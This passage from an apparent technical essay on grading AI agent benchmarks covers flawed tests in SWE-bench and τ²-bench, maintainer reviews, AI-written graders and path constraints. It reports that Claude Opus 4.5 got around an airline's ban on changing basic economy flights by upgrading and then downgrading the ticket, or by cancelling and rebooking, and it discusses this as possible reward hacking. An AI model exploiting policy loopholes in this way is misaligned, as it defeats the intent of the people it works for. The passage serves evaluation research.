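The choice of scoring rule can change which system ranks higher. In *Vero*'s main mode, GPT-5.5 at medium effort proved 65% of the specifications and Claude Opus 4.8 proved 60%, but GPT-5.5 completed only 2 of the 43 projects while Opus completed 8. Ye and colleagues count only completed projects, because easy specifications inflate partial scores and any unproven specification could hide a bug. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests everyday digital work, mean scores and pass rates mostly agree (a rank correlation of 0.90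 across 19 agents), but the coding agent Qwen Code running GPT-6 Sol ranks seventeenth by mean score and eighth by pass rate.

Many benchmarks report both. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark of scientific workflows, uses the share of fully completed tasks as its main result. It also gives the average score, but warns that the average isn't calibrated across tasks because each has its own rubric. It seems best to report both for order 118 too, with a pass rate for anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent and results for each check for the people improving it.

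Under all-or-nothing grading, one bad check can make a task impossible to pass. If each check independently has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting correct work, a task with 20 checks has an 18% chance of containing at least one that does.

### Checks that the task does not mention

The SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks has had this problem on a large scale. Each task starts from a real issue, such as a bug report, that a developer has already resolved with a pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code). The agent receives the issue and the old code. The grader runs the tests from the pull request, which the agent never sees, along with older tests that should still pass. The submission fails if any test fails. The developer wrote the new tests to check one fix, and they often depend on its details.

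One task comes from an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user complained that a function ignored its `copy` argument. To pass the test, the agent must produce a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on in a discussion it can't read. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. The company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers reviewed each task, and it was discarded if any of them found a serious fault. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. These rates probably overstate how many tasks were faulty, since a single objection was enough, but OpenAI wanted to keep only tasks that were clearly fair. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench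 Verified.

Even this screening missed a lot. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. These were the ones that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they found. They judged that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description:

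- 35.5% had tests that insist on unstated details of the implementation, which OpenAI calls *narrow* tests.
- 18.8% had tests for functions that the description never requested, which it calls *wide* tests.
- 5.1% had other faults.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows how a test can be too narrow. The task is to make pylint's diagram generator read type hints, so that a diagram shows the type of each parameter. The developer who fixed the original issue happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If an agent's solution produces correct diagrams but gives the function a different name, it fails because the import fails. A better test would run the generator on a small example and check that the types appear in the output.

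The wide tests in a task from sympy, an algebra library, have a different origin. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds solutions to $x^n\equiv a \pmod p$. The issue is that when $a$ is divisible by $p$, zero is a solution, but the function leaves it out. For instance, zero should be among the solutions of $x^5\equiv 17^2 \pmod{17}$. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and made the function work when $p$ is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task describes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the other tests. The evaluator could describe all three issues in the task or drop the tests for the other two.

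OpenAI picked the 138 problems for their high failure rate, and unfair tests are one reason why models fail, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, which would be 16.4% of the 500 if no others were flawed, but some of the 362 unaudited problems probably are. Tests that are too weak, for example, would tend to make a problem look easy, so an audit of failures is a poor way to find them.

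Unstated requirements also give an advantage to models that have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks.

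In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation too. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the company's audit of them. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and past attempts and flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task repeatedly and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

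The agents could search each project's code and run its tests, which helped them tell whether a developer could infer a requirement from nearby code or had no way to guess it. OpenAI sorted the faults into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, misleading prompts that contradict the tests, and tests with such low coverage that incomplete work can pass. The reviews differed most on low coverage, which was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the pipeline.

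The filter covered all the public tasks, so the 30% is an estimate for the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. It may be too low, since the 445 tasks that passed the filter received no closer review. The estimate also casts doubt on the top score of 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks.

The same fault has appeared in smaller projects. For *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which builds coding benchmarks automatically, three engineers checked 58 grader verdicts on 30 randomly chosen tasks and rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed a submission because the task description left out details of the original patch. Only one engineer rated each task, so the line between arguable and wrong is uncertain.

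Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. The second score would be especially useful because it would show how much of a model's result depends on the faulty tasks.

### Outcomes that leave too much out

A grader can be right about everything it checks and still leave much of what the user wants unchecked. *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, an August 2025 study by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

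METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand to see whether the projects could merge them (add them to the official code) without substantial further work. None was ready, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had problems with formatting or types, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

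The study was small, the reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and both projects have unusually high standards. A follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), addressed some of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before and accepted only 68%, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this adjustment, the rates were still 24 percentage points below the models' pass rates on the automated tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

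METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because they had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also old by now.

"A maintainer would merge it" is closer to what a software team wants than "the tests pass", but it makes a poor expected outcome on its own. Maintainers rejected 32% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted, which suggests that two experts will often disagree, although some rejections may have come from the artificial setting, in which the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks. The standard can also be unfair to agents that weren't prompted to write proper tests, so METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing ones. An evaluator who cares about tests and documentation should ask for them in the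 task and check for them. Otherwise the result supports only the claim that the agent fixed the bug.

Even a formal proof covers only what the specification includes, so if speed matters, the specification has to require it. One *Vero* project solves the assignment problem, such as matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The 409-line reference program uses an efficient method, but three of the four agents replaced it with a program that tries every possible matching, because this is much easier to prove correct. Their programs met all 19 specifications, but with 20 workers and 20 jobs they would have to try more than two quintillion matchings. Ye and colleagues accept these solutions as correct but note that nobody could use them in production.

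### Outcomes that contradict the instruction

METR's time-horizon benchmark measures how long a task, in human working time, AI agents can complete. In several of its tasks, the agent's instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader passed only submissions that exceeded it. According to Anthropic, models such as Claude lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. This mismatch is worse than an impossible task because an impossible task fails every model equally.

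*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) removed 15 of the 170 tasks in METR's original benchmark and updated 53, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the tasks were easy to game or the scoring had errors.

Order 118 could have the same fault. Suppose the policy lets agents refund up to $40 without a manager's approval, but the grader requires approval for refunds of $40 or more. For a $40 refund, the grader would fail an agent that follows the policy and pass one that asks for unnecessary approval. A task with an order of $25 or $90 wouldn't reveal the mistake. Evaluators can catch it by writing tasks with values exactly at each limit and reference solutions that do only what the instruction requires.

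### Outcomes that nothing can satisfy

The parts of an expected outcome can also contradict each other. If one check requires every order record to stay unchanged and another requires order 118 to have the status "refunded", no submission can pass both. Running the reference solution exposes the contradiction immediately, and one passing submission proves that the checks are compatible.

*Vero*'s specifications are harder to check because they often cover infinitely many inputs, and no number of test runs can show that the reference program meets them. Ye and colleagues therefore let agents submit a proof that the benchmark is faulty. An agent can prove that the reference program violates its specifications, that no program could meet a particular specification, or that no program could meet several specifications together, though each can be met alone. Lean checks the proof, and a person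 then compares the specification with the original source code.

While building the benchmark, the team found 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 projects through this process. In one project, two specifications described how a function should classify characters in Base64, a way of writing data as text. One required the function to recognise "=" as padding, but the other required it to reject every character whose code lies between those of "9" (57) and "A" (65). The code for "=" is 61, so no program could satisfy both. Manual review had missed this conflict, and excluding "=" from the range fixed it.

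Outright conflicts like this were rare. Of the 38 faults, 18 came from mistakes in translating the original code into Lean and 17 from missing conditions. For example, three specifications stated that combining two bit strings preserves the length of the first, which is false if the second is shorter. They needed the condition that both strings have the same length. Four other specifications in the same project failed for extremely long strings, and a second AI auditor found that the team's first repair was also wrong. After the final repair, the team proved that the reference program met all seven specifications, because ruling out one counterexample would not have shown that they were true.

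Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of the 38 faults and OpenAI's Codex found 30, so Codex added only five that Claude had missed. If some program could satisfy a specification, neither model could have proved that the specification described the wrong behaviour, so people still had to check every specification against what the software was meant to do.

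## Accepting other correct solutions

The expected outcome for order 118 leaves open how the agent verifies the customer and how it words the confirmation, so many different submissions can meet it. An *acceptable alternative* is a submission that differs from the reference solution and still meets every requirement of the task. If $R$ is the set of requirements and $s^*$ is the reference solution, a submission $s$ is an acceptable alternative when

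$$s\neq s^*\quad\text{and}\quad s\text{ meets every requirement in }R$$

This definition does not depend on similarity to the reference solution. A transcript can be correct with twice as many steps as the reference and entirely different wording, while a refund of $400 is wrong even though it differs from the correct amount by only one zero.

### Form, implementation and route

An alternative solution can give the same answer in another form, such as "forty dollars" for "$40.00". It can be a different implementation, such as a program with different code but the same behavior, or two $20 refunds instead of one $40 refund. It can also reach the same result through different steps. An agent might ask a security question where the reference solution emails a code, or look through the customer's older orders first. The overly strict tests in SWE-bench mostly reject different implementations,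 for instance because a helper function has the wrong name.

A partly correct solution still fails at least one requirement. An agent that refunds order 118 correctly without telling the customer may deserve partial credit, but its work is not an acceptable alternative.

Loopholes are harder to separate from correct solutions, because a loophole meets the requirements as written but defeats their purpose. Suppose a shop's policy tells the agent to email the customer a code and check the reply before issuing a refund, but doesn't say which address to use. A thief gives the agent a new address, reads the code back and collects the refund. The agent has met every written requirement, but if the policy had required an address already on the account, the same actions would be wrong. The evaluator should fix the requirements when a loophole is found, because otherwise the verdict depends on who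 is grading.

### The flight that the airline would not change

A case from τ²-bench shows how hard it can be to decide which solutions to accept. The agent works for an airline whose policy forbids changes to basic economy flights. A customer with such a ticket wants to fly two days later, and the expected outcome is a refusal. But the policy lets every passenger change cabin and lets passengers outside basic economy change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights. The grader marked this as a failure, although Anthropic considers it a better solution for the user.

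There is a good argument for a pass. The agent was told to follow the policy, which permits each of the two steps. The customer also pays the difference in fare, so if the airline forbids changes to cheap tickets to make people pay for flexibility, this customer has done so. It also seems that the agent couldn't infer from the text that it was expected to refuse.

One argument for a fail is that the agent works for the airline, so a happier customer isn't enough to justify a pass. The clause on cabin changes lets basic economy passengers change cabin "without changing the flights", which suggests that the upgrade wasn't meant to be a way round the ban. The ban would also have little effect if any agent could get round it in two steps.

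Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "legitimate" but adds that clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking (gaming the rules) in other contexts. The model's more detailed system card, however, calls it a path "to an outcome the policy was designed to prevent". The system card also describes two variants. In one, the model downgraded the ticket again after changing the flights. In the other, it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

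The plain upgrade seems to me the most defensible of these, because the customer gets a ticket that allows changes. Downgrading afterwards looks like a loophole, since the customer may get the flexibility without keeping the more expensive ticket. But reasonable experts could disagree about all of this, so the task doesn't meet the requirement that two experts reach the same verdict.

Anthropic fixed the policy by adding that the airline wanted to prevent changes by any route, and the model stopped using the loopholes. The original task had therefore measured how the model interprets an ambiguous policy rather than whether it obeys a clear one.

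Anthropic also corrected other faults in the airline tasks and sent its fixes to the benchmark's maintainers. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, Sonnet 4.5's from 70% to 77.4%, and Opus 4.1's from 63% to 77.9%, which put Opus 4.1 slightly ahead of Sonnet 4.5. The loopholes explain only part of these changes, and Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but it advised against using the original airline section to compare models at all. Others have also found faults in the earlier τ-bench. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, removes 24 of the 50 airline tasks because of wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions and similar faults.

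### Recognising another form of the answer

The simplest way to accept several forms of an answer is to list them all and pass any submission that matches one. This works for a small closed set, such as country codes, but if the evaluator forgets a form, the grader rejects correct submissions that use it.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a list in a grader that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a retail task. The grader recognises office items by keywords such as "keyboard", "chair" and "headset", but the list doesn't include "headphones". The grader therefore counts only two of the three office items in an order, and it rejects all nine correct submissions. A grader can also accept wrong work if it looks for a list entry anywhere in a longer text. For example, it would find "$40" in both "I have refunded $400" and "I can't refund your $40".

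*Normalisation* converts the system's answer and the expected answer to a common form before comparing them. For an amount of money, the grader could turn number words into digits, identify the currency, and express the result in cents. Then "$40", "40.00 USD" and "forty dollars" all become 4,000 US cents. Each conversion discards information, which sometimes matters. A grader that strips the currency sign will accept 40 euros when the correct answer is 40 dollars, and one that ignores capitalisation will accept a password with the wrong capitals.

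Numerical answers often need a tolerance as well. A common rule accepts $x$ when it is close enough to the reference value $x^*$:

$$|x-x^*|\le\max(a,\;b\,|x^*|)$$

Here $b$ is a relative tolerance, such as 0.05 for 5%, and $a$ is an absolute one, which is necessary because 5% of a number near zero is almost nothing. The grader rejects answers that differ only by rounding if the tolerance is too small, and accepts wrong ones if it is too large. For order 118, a 5% tolerance would accept any refund from $38 to $42, so the right tolerance is zero.

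Lists of accepted answers and normalisation usually don't work well for free text, such as the agent's message to the customer. The evaluator can instead give a language model the requirement, the reference answer and the submission, and ask whether the submission means the same as the reference answer. The model can accept wrong answers, reject correct ones and give inconsistent verdicts.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026) tested the model that grades MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tool-use tasks. When given identical input twice, at the setting that should minimise randomness, the model changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Paraphrasing may account for only about half of these, because the model also withheld full marks on 25 tasks when given the reference answer word for word. Its instructions specify a 5% tolerance for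 numbers, but on 100 tasks it failed values that were 4% off, and on 40 it passed values that were 6% off. A program can apply a tolerance exactly, so it makes sense to extract the numbers for a program to check and leave only the wording to the model.

### Recognising another implementation

When many programs or documents are correct, the grader can check for properties that every correct one must have, as Vero's specifications do. For a program that sorts a list, the output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. If the grader checks only the order, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

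The grader can also run the submission on several inputs and compare the results with those of the reference solution. One input isn't enough, because an incorrect solution can return the right result by coincidence. Suppose the task is to write a database query for the total that the shop has refunded on order 118. One agent adds up the refunds for that order, and another adds up all refunds to the customer who placed it. If the customer has placed only one order, both queries return the same total.

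To tell them apart, the evaluator builds several small databases, including one in which the same customer has also received a refund on order 97. Others might contain duplicate rows, missing values or no refunds at all. The grader runs both queries on each database and passes the submission if the results always match, ignoring the order of the rows unless the question specifies one. A wrong query can still pass if it happens to return the right result on every database. The grader can also reject a correct query if a database contains a case that the question doesn't specify how to handle, such as a pending refund.

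Sometimes the evaluator can create inputs with known answers and doesn't need a reference program. One task in Zhang and colleagues' tests is to write a program that uses ultrasonic signals to locate damage on a plate 0.4 metres square. The environment comes with a placeholder program that always answers with the plate's centre. One generated grader supplied only signals from an undamaged plate. Since there was no damage to find, it accepted any point on the plate, and the placeholder passed. Another grader altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points and required each answer to be within 3 centimetres of the correct point. The placeholder was 5.7 centimetres off and failed, while the reference program found all three points.

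### Recognising another route

Anthropic advises evaluators to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the evaluator didn't expect. Evaluators usually do this by comparing final states. The evaluator runs the reference solution from a clean starting environment and saves the result. The grader then compares each submission's final state with that result, ignoring differences that don't matter, such as timestamps and automatically generated record numbers.

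This method rejects correct work if several final states are acceptable, as with the two $20 refunds. It accepts wrong work if the final state doesn't record something that the task requires. It also needs a reference state that somebody has produced. In a task that Yin and colleagues examined, a customer wants to exchange a pair of earbuds. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one grader that reconstructs the expected state by replaying an exchange the model had never managed to run. That grader rejected all nine correct submissions. With another harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent), the same model carried out the exchange first, saved the result and used it in a second grader. This one accepted all nine correct submissions. Both graders rejected all eight wrong submissions.

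### What happened on CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers, has become a standard example of overly rigid grading. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could reproduce the expected number exactly. After fixes and a switch to a less constrained harness, the score was 95%.

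Each fault needs a different repair. For the rounded number, the evaluator can specify the number of decimal places in the task and have the grader round the reference value to match. An ambiguous description needs rewriting. For a random result, the evaluator can run the reference solution many times and accept values within the range of those runs.

The 53-point jump reflects a change of harness as well as corrections to the grading. The leaderboard lists Opus 4.5 at 42.22% with the original harness, CORE-Agent, and at 77.78% with Claude Code. The maintainers write in their note on *CORE-Bench Hard* that the model did far better with Claude Code, "especially after fixing a few grading errors via manual scoring". If 77.78% is the score before those corrections, as the note suggests, the new harness accounts for about 36 of the 53 points and the other fixes for about 17, which is still a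 large effect. The maintainers explain in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that they spent three days validating the result before declaring the benchmark solved.

### The weakest sufficient check

For all these methods, a good rule is to use the weakest check that still separates correct submissions from wrong ones, because anything stricter rejects correct work without catching more errors. The middle column of this table applies the rule to the five checks for order 118.

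| Requirement | Too strict | Weakest sufficient check | Too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 to the original card | There is one refund record, for $40 | Completed refunds to that card total $40, and no money went elsewhere | A refund record exists for order 118 |
| Change nothing else | The database is identical to the reference solution's final state | Only the permitted records differ from the first snapshot | No other order has changed status |
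| Read the refund rules first | The agent's first action opens the rules | The agent opened the rules before any refund | The agent mentions the rules |
| Verify the customer first | The agent emailed a code | A method that the policy allows succeeded before any refund | The customer's date of birth appears in the chat |
| Confirm afterwards | The message contains "$40" | After the refund, a message says that it went through and misstates nothing | The agent sent some message after the refund |

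The weakest sufficient check can be very strict. For the refund amount, it is exact equality, because $39.99 is wrong. Zhang and colleagues give a version of this rule to models that write graders, but they also forbid exact equality on any field that the task doesn't explicitly require to match exactly. The shop's policy never says "exactly $40", so a model that followed this instruction literally might write a grader that accepts a refund of $39.

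Whether a check is strict enough depends on which wrong submissions the evaluator considers. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the agent must predict which positions in six protein sequences carry an unnamed feature. In the training examples, the feature occurs only at cysteine, an amino acid. A grader from Qwen Code used a guessed rule for the right answer, required an exact match and rejected the reference solution. The Veritas grader checked only the format and that every listed position was a cysteine. It accepted the reference solution and rejected all six wrong submissions in the test, but those submissions had missing or damaged answer files. A correctly formatted file that listed the wrong cysteines would pass, so the check is too weak for this task even though it made no errors in the test.

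### Graders written by AI

Writing careful graders takes time, so developers increasingly ask AI models to do it. In October 2026, Yin and colleagues tested how well this works on 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks. They gave each model the instruction and environment that an agent solving the task would receive. The model wrote a grading program and could try it on examples of its own. Yin and colleagues then ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden submissions. Of these, 1,566 were correct, including 840 reference solutions with cosmetic changes and 504 that used another implementation or route.

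Across 19 models with the same harness, the graders accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of correct submissions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of wrong ones. Every model was worse at accepting correct work than at rejecting wrong work. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall result, accepting 67.4% of correct submissions and rejecting 94.6% of wrong ones. Acceptance was much higher when the grader only had to check a set of tool calls (79.2% on average across the models) than when it had to judge a code patch (40.2%) or a change in the environment (27.7%). Some of the failures to accept correct work were crashes or timeouts, but for every model most were explicit rejections.

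GPT-6 Astra's graders accepted 69% of the reference solutions, 68% of the cosmetic variants and 57% of the alternative implementations and routes. The last group did worse, although the mix of tasks also differs between groups. Unusual solutions are only part of the problem, because the graders also rejected or failed to judge nearly a third of the reference solutions.

Most false rejections come from graders that reject everything. For nine models with detailed records, such graders produced 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections. In a separate run with GPT-6 Astra, 75 of its 222 graders failed every submission and produced 551 of the 587 false rejections. The other 147 graders wrongly rejected 36 of the remaining 1,015 correct submissions, or 3.5%.

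Most graders in that run accepted either all of the correct submissions or none of them, so the average acceptance rate of about 64% doesn't describe a typical grader. An evaluator with a reference solution could run each grader on it once, discard the graders that reject it, and be left with good graders for about two thirds of the tasks. A model that writes graders for tasks without a reference solution has to produce a correct submission itself before it can make this check.

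GPT-6 Astra wrote a grader for banking task 044 in τ²-bench, which requires the agent to submit a credit-card application for a customer and record why the customer wanted to close an account. To catch unrelated changes, GPT-6 Astra listed the permitted tools and had the grader fail any submission that used another one. The list left out a query that looks up the customer's past disputes, although the task allows this query and it only reads data. All nine correct submissions used it, so the grader rejected them all as containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation". A less strict check that compared the database before and after would have been better.

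GPT-6 Astra tested this grader on a submission it judged correct. The test failed because the model had used up its 20 permitted runs in the environment, and it delivered the grader anyway, with an acknowledgement that the testing was incomplete. When Yin and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the number of tasks on which it used up its runs rose from 4 to 77, out of 127 that needed the environment, and the overall quality of its graders barely changed.

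Self-tests can also pass and still miss the fault, because the model that misunderstood the task writes both the grader and the test. Three examples from Yin and colleagues show the pattern:

- For a bug in Django, GPT-6 Astra's grader refused any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The task has no such rule, and all four correct patches edited one. The model's own test patch edited a different file, so it passed.
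- For a DNA-analysis task, Qwen3.7 Plus wrote a grader that treated a missing optional setting as blank, although the task gives it a default value. Every test that the model expected to pass supplied the setting. The grader rejected four of the nine correct submissions.
- For a task about cancelling bookings, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its test call in JSON, a common data format, which was the only form that its grader could read. The reference solution used ordinary Python syntax, and the grader rejected it.

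More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Wrong submissions wouldn't have either, because a grader with an unjustified rule also rejects those. A second grader for the Django task protected only the test files and then ran the patched code. It accepted all four correct patches. Both graders rejected all ten wrong ones, so the ban on `__init__.py` caught no additional wrong patches.

Yin and colleagues recommend testing each condition with a correct submission that varies something the task leaves open, in addition to tracing the condition to the task's instructions, as MAC-Bench's reviewers did. For order 118, a model whose grader requires an emailed code should test that grader on a transcript that uses a security question instead. Yin and colleagues haven't measured how much this helps. They chose their examples to explain failures, so the examples don't show how common each mistake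 is.

### Veritas

*Veritas*, from November 2026, tries to improve AI-written graders by changing the model's instructions and materials. Zhang and colleagues added three things to OpenCode, an open-source coding agent.

An *evidence header* lists for the model what the grader will see, such as the messages and the database before and after the run. If the database can show whether a requirement holds, the grader goes by the database, even if the conversation suggests otherwise. In one banking task, a grader from plain OpenCode accepted a run with no identity check on record because the customer's date of birth appeared in the chat. The Veritas grader found no database record of the check and rejected the run. If no evidence can show whether a requirement holds, the grader leaves it unchecked.

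A *rule library* supplies 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations, which the model can search for requirements that the task doesn't state. In one airline task, a customer asked for her full free baggage allowance. Without the library, Claude Code looked at past basic economy bookings, found no bags and concluded that the allowance was zero. With the library, it found a rule that ties the allowance to membership and correctly answered one bag. The rule covered a different cabin, so the model still had to guess. The rule also came from another task in the same benchmark, and a developer in a new field wouldn't have a library so close to the test.

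Under nine *authoring principles*, the model should judge results instead of implementation details, fail submissions that only claim success, use the weakest sufficient comparison, and make sure the grader loads.

Zhang and colleagues removed tasks and submissions that failed their screening, then compared the graders' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official graders. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa and counted a missing verdict as wrong. All the harnesses ran the same model, GLM-5.2.

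| Benchmark | Best of seven ordinary harnesses | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.726 (Claude Code) | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.693 (pi) | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.387 (Codex) | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.474 (OpenCode) | 0.548 |

Veritas is ahead on all four, but not by much. Most results come from a single run, and two runs of plain Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, which is more than its gap to Veritas. Scores vary much more among ordinary harnesses, from 0.164 to 0.726 on τ²-bench, so the choice of harness matters even when the model stays the same.

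Veritas's advantage also depends on the model. With Qwen3.7 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash, it beat each vendor's own harness on all four benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex did better on the three benchmarks where both produced enough graders to compare.

Zhang and colleagues then removed one part at a time. On τ²-bench, kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.726 without the evidence header, to 0.472 without the rule library and to 0.250 without the authoring principles. The drop from removing the header is small enough to be noise. Plain OpenCode, with none of the three, scored 0.563, so using the header and library without the principles was worse than using none of them. The header and library led the model to write more checks, and without the principles, those checks rejected more correct work.

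Even with all three parts, the graders remain too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they rejected 97% of submissions in which nothing was done and 89% of those that Zhang and colleagues had cut short or damaged, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of this, since only 7 of 189 submissions had no verdict.

The kappa figures are also weak evidence of whether a grader accepts alternative solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, the test submissions were the developers' own patch, the same patch with a line missing, and an empty patch. The only correct submission was the reference solution, so a grader could get a perfect kappa of 1 and still reject every other correct fix.

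## Constraints on how the task is done

Some tasks have rules about how they are done, and the grader has to enforce those rules without also requiring the system to work the way the evaluator would. For example, a grader that checks only the final state would pass a system that refunded a customer whose identity nobody had checked.

### When a step belongs in the criteria

A *path constraint* is a requirement that a step occur, that a step not occur, or that steps follow a certain order. A preferred route is only how the evaluator would have done the task, and an efficiency measure counts the turns, tokens or time used. The reference solution for order 118 might open the refund rules before it looks up the order, but nobody at the shop would object to the reverse.

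Anthropic's sample grader for a refund task mixes a path constraint with an efficiency measure. It requires a call to verify identity and limits the conversation to ten turns. An agent that needed eleven turns to help a confused customer would fail, even if it did everything else correctly. A limit like this can be a real requirement, for instance if every identity check costs the shop a fee, but then the agent has to know about it. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tool use under explicit rules, puts such limits in the agent's instructions and classifies them separately from rules about order, such as obtaining authorisation before reading certain data.

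A step is a path constraint, and belongs in the criteria, if a submission with exactly the right final state would still be wrong when the step is missing or comes at the wrong time. Checking the customer's identity after the refund is wrong because the money may already have gone to a thief. Sending a confirmation before the refund is also wrong, because the message is false when the agent sends it. Whether the agent looks through the customer's older orders makes no difference, so the grader should ignore it.

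Whether to check for a particular step can depend on the set-up. The shop's policy requires the agent to read the refund rules first, presumably because an agent that works from memory gets the refund right only by luck. If the shop put the current rules in the agent's instructions, the agent would not need a separate call to open them, and the evaluator should drop the check.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents a harder case. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. It also predicts a plan for each task. In one τ²-bench run, an agent cancelled two duplicate flight bookings at a customer's request. AgentPex marked the agent down because the predicted plan included looking up the bookings again afterwards, and the agent had not done so. Sharma and colleagues defend the penalty because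 tool calls can fail silently. But these cancellations had succeeded, and AgentPex reported the omission only as a departure from its own plan, so checking again seems to be good practice rather than a path constraint.

### Required events, forbidden events and order

For a grader, a transcript is a sequence of events. Let $R$ be the set of required events, $F$ the set of forbidden events, and $a\prec b$ the rule that $a$ must come before $b$. A transcript satisfies the path constraints when:

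- every event in $R$ occurs;
- no event in $F$ occurs;
- whenever $a\prec b$, each occurrence of $b$ comes after some occurrence of $a$.

The rules form a *partial order* if they leave some pairs of events free to occur either way round. Order 118 has four required events and three rules:

$$\text{rules}\prec\text{refund},\qquad \text{identity}\prec\text{refund},\qquad \text{refund}\prec\text{confirmation}$$

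Four events can occur in $4!=24$ sequences. The refund must come third and the confirmation last, while the other two events can swap places, so the policy allows 2 of the 24. A check for the exact sequence in the reference solution accepts only one of those two. A check of the orders and payments in the final state doesn't test the sequence of events, so it accepts all 24, including the 22 that break the policy.

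| Order of events | Policy | Exact sequence | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, identity, refund, confirmation | Correct | Pass | Pass |
| Identity, rules, refund, confirmation | Correct | Fail | Pass |
| Rules, refund, identity, confirmation | Wrong | Fail | Pass |
| Rules, identity, confirmation, refund | Wrong | Fail | Pass |

The events need careful definitions. "Identity" has to mean a successful check on the person who placed order 118, since a failed check or a check on someone else shouldn't count. The words "each occurrence" matter because an agent could refund $20, verify the customer and then refund the other $20. A grader that looked only at the last refund would miss the unverified first one.

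A rule about order does not require either event to happen, so an agent that does nothing satisfies all three rules and fails only because the required events are missing. When the identity check fails and the agent should refuse, the evaluator can therefore keep the same three rules and remove the refund and its confirmation from the required events.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, write rules of this kind in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and a program checks them against the recorded tool calls. For example,

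$$G(\text{refund}\rightarrow F\,\text{confirmation})$$

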